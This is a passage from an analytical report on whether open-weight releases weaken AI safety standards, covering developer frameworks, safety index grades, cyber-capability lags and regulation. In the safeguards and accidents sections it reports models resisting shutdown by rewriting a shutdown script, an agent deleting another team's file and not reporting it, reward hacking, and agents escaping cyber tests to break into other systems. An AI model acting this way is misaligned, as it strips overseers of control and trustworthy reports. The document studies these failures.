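Anthropic's clause was broader because it also applied when another developer was only about to pass the threshold. Two companies could each have used the other's expected progress as a reason to lower their safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would also press the US government for regulation, which would at least have made the problem public.

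Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protections, which is more a general reservation than a rule. Meta wrote no clause about competitors' conduct, but it defined its most serious level of risk as a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, a model no longer meets that definition once another company's model makes the same catastrophe possible.

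OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. The other companies could take a competitor's release into account without telling anyone, so outsiders may never learn whether it affected a decision.

The clearest documented case of competitors influencing a framework is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which replaced its earlier promise to hold back models until adequate safeguards were ready. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead. This applies the reasoning behind the clauses to the whole policy. But Kaplan was talking about competitors in general, so his comment isn't evidence that an open-weight release caused the change.

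Companies have also become more cautious without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports.

### The case for comparing models

The best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that blocking a release that adds no risk protects nobody. If attackers can already download a model that scores 65, withholding an otherwise identical one that scores 64 doesn't stop them, but it deprives other people, including some defenders, of a model they could run on their own machines. DeepSeek's policy takes into account that security teams can run open models locally and build new safety tools with them. A developer that ignored the models already available could do a lot of testing and paperwork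 for no gain in safety.

This argument is strong when the models are interchangeable, but a score in one risk area isn't enough to show that they are. The new model may be smaller, cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. It may also have a different weakness. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so even a slightly less capable model can add some risk.

Comparing a candidate with existing models can also make release rules stricter. Suppose a developer sets a fixed danger threshold at 90 because nobody has seen a serious attack involving a weaker model. A new open-weight candidate scores 85 when the best closed model scores 80. The fixed threshold wouldn't trigger any extra review, but under DeepSeek's rules the candidate is L3. The comparison is useful because developers often don't know where the danger starts, and they have the least experience with the most capable model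 in a risk area.

A developer can also release a model without raising the threshold for others. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to limit the risk of releasing the weights. If Alibaba reduced a model's score from 65 to 55 before publishing it, the strongest open-weight model would still be the one that scores 60, and a rival's model at 64 would remain L2. This works only if outsiders can't restore the removed ability by fine-tuning.

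Developers could prevent most of the drift by using the comparison only to decide how much testing a model needs. A model at 64 could then get a lighter review after a release at 65, since researchers would already have some experience with models of that strength. But the developer would still check it against the same red line, and would have to withhold a model at 74 that failed, even if a competitor had already published one at 75.

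## Whether safety standards have fallen

Four of the largest AI developers have weakened their promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, and some have cited competitors as a reason. Over the same period, several developers improved their safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training to work on safety. Standards have therefore weakened in some ways and improved in others, and it is hard to attribute much of the change to open-weight releases.

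### What a race to the bottom would leave behind

If open releases were starting a race to the bottom, developers would probably test less after a rival's release. Suppose a closed developer tested its last model for six weeks, a rival published a free model about as good, and the developer then tested its next model for only four. Competition might explain the cut, but the developer might also have automated some tests or reused earlier results. Comparing it with a similar developer that faced no new rival would help separate these explanations. If the second developer's testing also fell, from six weeks to five, the free model would explain only one of the two weeks the first developer cut.

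Nobody has made this comparison, because developers rarely publish how long they test each model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time some testers got to examine new models from months to days because it wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient testing, partly through automation.

If developers were in a race, they would also cite their rivals when they lowered a standard. Such statements are useful because outsiders seldom learn why a company made a decision. But a company that wanted to drop an expensive rule anyway could use its competitors as an excuse. A company might also sincerely believe that the rule achieves nothing if everyone else ignores it.

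If competition is lowering standards, safeguards should also be weakest where companies compete hardest for users, as they do in consumer chatbots. There have been serious failures in that market. Companies have been sued over suicides, and people have used xAI's Grok to make sexual images. But popular products attract more misuse and more lawsuits even when their safeguards are no worse. A company may also loosen a filter because the filter was blocking harmless requests.

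### Promises that developers have weakened

The clearest evidence of decline comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer objected that under developers' frameworks "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute concluded that such conditions encourage a collective race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

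A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice. A company that promised to pause at a threshold it never reached may have behaved exactly like one that promised nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a C+. That grade rose to B- in July 2026, although Anthropic had dropped its strongest promise in between. OpenAI's grade stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. The grades depend on detail and outside review as well as firm commitments.

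Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause AI development. But neither offered to go first, and both wanted several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

The same four companies reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, which is a clear change of standard. Competition for defence contracts may have contributed to it. Free models probably had little to do with it, since the companies were competing for a government's business.

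### Grades for open and closed developers

Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 index, using evidence collected up to June 3. The index used 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each reviewer graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

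| Developer | Leading models | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | Closed since April 2026 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | Mostly open | 0.88 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Mostly open | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
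| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | Mostly open | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Mostly open | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five closed developers average 1.78 and the four mostly open ones 0.64. All five closed developers had published a safety framework, while none of the four open ones had done so by June. (DeepSeek published its policy summary in December.)

Even the leaders' testing had large gaps. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had asked independent experts to review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time, so testing before the public release came too late to prevent any harm from that internal use.

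Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower overall grade in July than in December. Two of them, Z.ai and DeepSeek, mostly release their weights, while the other two, OpenAI and xAI, keep their leading models closed. OpenAI's drop is doubtful, because the results table lists a C but a sentence elsewhere lists a C+, the same as in December. Part of the decline may also reflect changes in grading. The institute added indicators for military use and serious incidents, and reviewers may judge the same precautions more harshly once models become more dangerous.

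### Why open developers score lower

The developers' home countries are the most obvious alternative explanation, because the five closed developers are all American and the four open ones are Chinese or French. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of openness from differences in law, language and what companies usually tell the public. The institute gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation to reduce this problem, but this can't have removed it.

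Scores also vary with disclosure. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey average 1.83, and the four that didn't average 0.58. That gap is slightly wider than the one between closed and open developers. xAI, which keeps its leading models closed but didn't answer, scored below Z.ai, which releases models openly and did answer. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor safety work from poor transparency. A company with good practices has more reason to answer, so the low scorers may well have both problems.

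Company size explains less of the difference in grades, since Alibaba and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic but scored lower. Model capability probably explains more, because the three developers with the highest grades also make some of the most capable models and so have more dangers to test for. A developer with weaker models can reasonably do less testing, but the reviewers graded against absolute standards and made no allowance for that.

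Regulation has raised some standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to the rules they work under. But Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, a leader in regulating AI safety.

Meta's history is a useful comparison because the company's country stayed the same. Its grade rose from D to D+ over the period in which it closed its flagship model, as one would expect if openness had been holding its standards down. But Meta also published a more detailed framework and did more testing in that period, and it had legal reasons to do so whether or not it released its weights.

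### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

A developer's safeguards protect people only until a similar model without them is free to download. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

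AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

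The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the strongest closed model even at release.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro about 71 times, although a model that keeps failing at the same step may gain little from more attempts.

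AISI made no special effort to get the best from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The network had no staff defending it, which made it easier to attack than many real networks. It is unclear when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large gains in April 2026. The estimate covers only cyber ability, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at a similar four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

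These figures measure capability, and the lag can shorten without any developer becoming less careful. But a shorter lag makes each closed developer's precautions less effective. If a company bans an attacker from its service, the attacker may be able to download an equally capable model within half a year.

### Safeguards with and without a host

Service safeguards stay behind when someone downloads a model, and in AISI's tests the open models' built-in ones hardly got in the way.

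Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much service safeguards affect one model. DeepSeek commissioned the study but agreed the fee in advance and could not change or block the findings. Concordia tested the August 2026 version of V4 Pro and compared it with the April version, two other open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The shutdown results mentioned earlier come from this study. The model rewrote a shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without service safeguards and in 12% with them. But Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of how often it would resist shutdown in ordinary use, where it might behave better or worse. The comparison between 40% and 12% is more useful, because both figures come from the same kind of test.

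Concordia also used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies, which cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Service safeguards raised the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A host that runs V4 Pro without filters is therefore selling a much less safe product, even though it uses the same weights as DeepSeek.

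DeepSeek's August model was substantially safer than its April one. The improvement came during intense competition among open developers, shortly after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, so this comparison doesn't support the idea of a race to the bottom. But DeepSeek started from a low base. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that the latest model had stronger controls than its predecessors but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

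Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, for example, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. These limits make its weak safeguards less alarming, though Concordia warns that a less capable model can still be risky to deploy.

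Other open models do much better than DeepSeek's. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran several standard safety tests on three open models and one closed one, scoring each out of 100:

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting prompt injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
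| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 84.4 | 93.5 | 59.0 | 78.9 |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page, so that it obeys an attacker instead of its user. The overall score also covers data protection and factual accuracy.)

Kimi and Nemotron scored within 1.5 points of Opus overall, while DeepSeek scored about 15 points below them. The tests were small, with only ten scenarios in one part, so the differences between Kimi, Nemotron and Opus mean little, but DeepSeek's gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The tests used the models as their developers supplied them, before anyone had tried to remove their safeguards.

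### Cheating and accidents at closed developers

Closed models differ widely too. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

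Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Every model in it is closed:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
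| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also near the bottom, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't stop it from cheating. Google's three results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so differences in how it trained each model probably matter more here than its general policy on safety or openness.

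The true rates may be higher. AISI uses a language model to monitor its own cyber tests for cheating, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

The newest closed models also differ in how well they resist misuse. Gray Swan found that jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 20 times would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 69% chance with Neon. A closed model's host can ban an account after repeated attempts. An open model with an equally low failure rate would still be easier to misuse, because people can run it themselves, without a host that could ban them.

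Some of the most serious known accidents have involved closed developers. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and its reviewers cited the use of Grok to make sexual images of people, including minors. The family of Adam Raine, a user who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. An Alibaba agent also acted without permission, though reviewers thought the company handled the incident properly.

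Closed developers have more users than most open ones and run some of the most capable agents, so they would probably have more accidents even if they were just as careful. Accidents with open models on private computers are also less likely to become publicly known.

### Delays, pauses and shared tools

Some developers have accepted commercial costs for the sake of safety. OpenAI gave an early example when it delayed gpt-oss in 2025. Two larger ones followed in November 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a pause in its internal training and Anthropic postponed its next main training run until January. 刘 reports that Anthropic did so to gain time for better safeguards. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors.

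A two-month delay is expensive because leading models quickly lose customers to newer ones. The companies also acted without waiting for everyone else, though they had said earlier in the year that a general pause would need agreement among competitors. Their decision shows that competition does not always force developers to lower their standards.

The delays don't show that competitive pressure has disappeared. Both companies had other reasons to slow down, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, lawsuits and government attention. Customers may not notice a pause in training for months, but they quickly notice a late release. 刘 doubts that voluntary safety commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests, and neither pause has lasted long enough to test that.

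Developers also share safety tools. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an open-weight model that checks requests and replies for dangerous content, and in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for similar work. A small host can run such a model as a filter instead of building its own. This could restore some of the protection that doesn't come with a downloaded model, but only at hosts that choose to run a filter.

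Some safety research also depends on open weights. Researchers generally need the weights to examine the calculations inside a model or to find out how fine-tuning damages its safety training. AISI has a team whose work partly relies on them. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that some closed developers give special access to people working on defence, but that academics studying offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Open models let these academics do their work without a company's permission.

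In the same article, Avijit Ghosh, who researches AI policy at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A company that gives a well-behaved model access to all its files may be taking a bigger risk than one that runs a worse-behaved model in isolation. This complicates any comparison of models, because neither the index nor a test of the weights alone would detect that difference in risk.

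### Whether customers reward safety

Competition would push safety standards up if customers paid enough for safety, but there is little sign that they pay enough for safeguards against misuse. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, even though the models were easy to jailbreak. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. Customers chose these models mainly because they were cheap and capable.

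Anthropic has both the highest safety grade and many paying customers, but it is not a clear counterexample. Its models are also popular for programming, so customers may be paying for that instead, and nobody has separated the effect of safety on demand from that of programming.

Strict safeguards can even drive customers away, as they did when refusals led Hugging Face to use a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in. Those refusals weren't necessarily wrong, because the same analysis could help an attacker, but Hugging Face still needed another supplier. A security company that is refused often enough may switch permanently.

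Customers have a much stronger reason to care about cheating. If the shoe shop's assistant marks a complaint as resolved without sending the refund, the shop loses a customer. Customers can use Gray Swan's results to compare models on this point before buying. The Future of Life Institute similarly aims for its index to create reputational pressure by making companies' safety practices visible.

Hosts would provide a better test of what customers will pay for. Several of them sell the same open-weight model, so researchers could compare two with similar prices and speeds, only one of which filters dangerous requests. If the filtered service attracted no more customers than the other, that would suggest that buyers place little value on this kind of protection.

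### After DeepSeek R1 and after Kimi K3

If open releases make developers less careful, the effect should be strongest after the best models are released. DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 are the obvious cases, and what followed them was quite different.

Safety standards seemed to loosen after R1's release, though R1 may not have been the cause. Within three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published safety frameworks that let them take competitors' behaviour into account, and the report of shorter testing at OpenAI appeared in April. But companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025, so several were due anyway. Anthropic's policy had also included a clause about competitors since October 2024, before R1 came out.

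After K3, the clearest changes were towards caution. DeepSeek improved its model's safeguards in August, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training in November, and DeepSeek published conditions for releasing weights in December. Crediting K3 with these decisions would be just as wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that K3 came out, and models had become far more dangerous since R1.

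Together, the two cases are evidence against the idea that a strong open release always makes everyone less careful. A weaker effect is still possible, because closed developers might have slowed down sooner or for longer without K3. To find out, researchers would need dated records of how long each developer tested each model, what it found and why it decided to release the model. Companies may have this information in their files, but it isn't public.

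The evidence that competition in general has lowered safety standards is stronger than the evidence that open models have. Developers have publicly cited their rivals when weakening safety promises, but they seldom name an open-weight release as the reason. They were also competing with other closed developers that were launching stronger models every few weeks.

### More risk at the same standard

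Danger can increase even if every developer is as careful as before. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. If the next model has equally good safeguards but lets each successful misuser do three times as much damage, the total damage triples. If its safeguards stopped 97% instead, only 30 people would succeed, but the total damage would still be 80% higher than with the first model.

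Cyber ability has grown fast enough for this to matter. AISI measures it by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. That time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, according to a February 2026 estimate reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At this rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. If open models stay the same number of months behind, the tasks they can complete will lengthen just as fast.

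The lag has also shrunk, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. At the same doubling rate, the best closed models can now handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can, down from 2.4 to 4.4 times. People who download models are therefore getting closer to the best closed models even as those models improve.

This increase in danger is different from a fall in standards and needs a different remedy. If competition has made developers careless, they need a reason to stop undercutting one another. If models have outgrown precautions that were once adequate, developers need stronger precautions than they have ever had, so restoring the promises they made in 2024 would not be enough.

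## Laws and agreements that change the incentives

In the example of two developers choosing between thorough and skimpy testing, each gained 1 by skimping, whatever the other did. A fine of more than 1 for skimping would outweigh that gain, so both would test thoroughly. If regulators caught only half of the skimpers, the fine would have to be more than 2.

Existing laws affect these incentives indirectly. The European Union and California mainly require developers to assess their models and report what they find. The US government has relied on voluntary agreements, backed by the threat of export controls. Some of these rules are less strict for open releases than for closed ones, which can give developers a reason to publish weights.

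### The EU's open-source exemption

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Article 53 waives the first two duties, but not the other two, if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it.

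An explanatory passage in the Act denies the exemption to models that a developer sells or otherwise monetises, for example through technical support or a software platform. Taken literally, that could exclude any company that sells hosting alongside a free download. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are more lenient. They allow purely optional paid services, which should include hosting if people can use the weights fully without buying anything. The developer loses the exemption if commercial users have to pay, or if its own service is the only way to get the model.

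The guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences limit use to research, restrict companies with many users or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. The licences of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 contain no such conditions. The licences of Kimi K3, Ergo and MiniMax M3 probably don't qualify, because they require large hosts to get the developer's permission. A developer that charges hosts therefore loses the exemption and must produce two sets of documents, but these cost much less than it would earn from a share of the hosts' revenue.

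The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The number of calculations is roughly six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is a third of the threshold, although the two models got similar scores on many tests. The presumption thus favours developers that train efficiently, regardless of what their models can do, though the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

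Above the threshold, open and closed developers alike must notify the Commission, test their models (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Protection from theft means little once anyone can download the weights. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest models, these rules come close to a testing duty that every competitor shares.

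### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no open-source exemption. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish basic information about each new model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

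Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They may weaken the framework, but they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for them to quietly lower a standard in response to a competitor doing so.

The revenue limit leaves out many open developers, including Z.ai and MiniMax. Amazon and Nvidia are far above it and would have to meet the full requirements for any model above the computing threshold. Two companies could therefore sell access to similar open models while only one had to publish its risk assessments.

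SB 53 also makes it harder for developers to justify each risky release by pointing to the last one. A developer needn't count the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form, but only if that source isn't an AI model. If a competitor releases a model that outputs instructions for making a weapon, the next developer must still count the risk of its own model doing the same.

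SB 53's maximum penalty is small, at $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. The law probably has more effect through publicity and its protection for whistleblowers. It may not survive. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws, though Congress had not enacted it by July 2026.

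### How a weak safety floor can backfire

Regulators could instead set a minimum level of safety only for the products that companies build on general-purpose models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make the finished product less safe.

Their game has one developer and one specialist that adapts its model, such as a company selling support assistants. The developer brings the model to a safety level β0, and the specialist then raises it to β1. Safer products earn more, so revenue equals β1. If the two split it equally and each unit of safety work costs more than the one before, their profits are:

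**Developer: β1 / 2 − β0²**

**Specialist: β1 / 2 − (β1 − β0)²**

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because any further safety would cost more than half of the revenue it brings in. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.188.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. The developer can then do no safety work and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. That costs the specialist 0.240 of its 0.245 in revenue, but it stays in business because it still makes a small profit. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

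The table adds other floors, calculated from the same formulas:

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's safety work (β0) | Final safety (β1) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
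| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping its safety work. A floor of 0.6 makes the product safer, but the developer does only enough safety work to keep the specialist from quitting, which leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it.

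Legal safety floors on both companies can work much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies couldn't reach this result through promises alone, because once the developer had done its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.313 instead of 0.250). The developer's profit would then fall to 0.125, so a developer that expects this won't do the extra work. The law makes the specialist's promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

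These floors can be too strict. If the specialist's floor is always twice the developer's, both companies gain from any developer floor between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75 they would be better off without the law, and above 1 they would quit.

The game covers only safety that customers pay for, so it offers little insight into preventing attacks on strangers. It also has no rival developers. Open weights would change the game mainly by reducing the developer's share of the revenue. If that share were a tenth, the developer would do little safety work, and a weak floor on specialists would backfire only between 0.475 and 0.5. But the pair of floors that helped everyone before would now cost the developer 0.25 and leave it an income of only 0.1, so it would withdraw the model. Lower floors on both could still help. A regulator that sets one floor for everybody, at a level suited to closed developers,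 could therefore drive out the open ones.

### The July 2026 letter and who signed it

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about whether to restrict open models at all. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft and dated July 24, 2026, opposed restrictions. Nvidia's copy (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and Microsoft's later copy (2026) has about 270.

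Most of the letter's signatories gain from free models in some way. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI host open models. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify buy AI or might do so, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in companies that need cheap AI. Anthropic is not on the list, but OpenAI and Google are. Signing required little of them, because the letter opposes restrictions without committing anyone to release a model.

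Commercial interest doesn't make the letter wrong. The signatories concede the main objection, that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that many outside researchers will find weaknesses that one company misses. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

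The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. US officials accuse Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. The signatories want the government to pursue unlawful copying without restricting the technique in general.

### What US review covers

The U.S. government's review of advanced models seems not to cover open releases. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could regard the framework as voluntary after that. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on June 26, at the government's request, and reportedly got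 approval for a broad launch on July 8.

The administration finished the framework in August but has kept it secret. Three people familiar with it told POLITICO that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports more narrowly that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Under that wording, the government might still review a model that a company first sells as a service and later publishes the weights for.

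If open models are exempt, a developer can avoid a twelve-day delay by publishing its weights, which matters to a company that quickly loses customers to newer models. So far the exemption has probably changed few decisions, because the framework covers frontier models and most open models are less advanced. It will matter more as that gap closes. Some experts told Axios that the exemption favours Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models and have no reason to seek the US government's approval.

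On September 29, six companies agreed to a set of safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside auditor and puts a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

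These duties apply to a company however it releases its models, so an auditor could examine how Meta, Google or Nvidia tests an open-weight model before release. After release, the company can monitor only the copies it runs itself. The accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers haven't signed it.

### For and against restricting open models

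*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes a general ban on open models but argues that they should go through the same review as closed ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from its environment during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy argues that it would be strange if that plan excused the successor from testing. Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

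MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban a model that fails. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since copies spread around the world within minutes. He replies that most people get models from Hugging Face or run them on the big American clouds, and the law can reach both. This is convincing for a model as large as K3, although a well-funded foreign attacker could still run it. It is much less convincing for a model that fits on a laptop.

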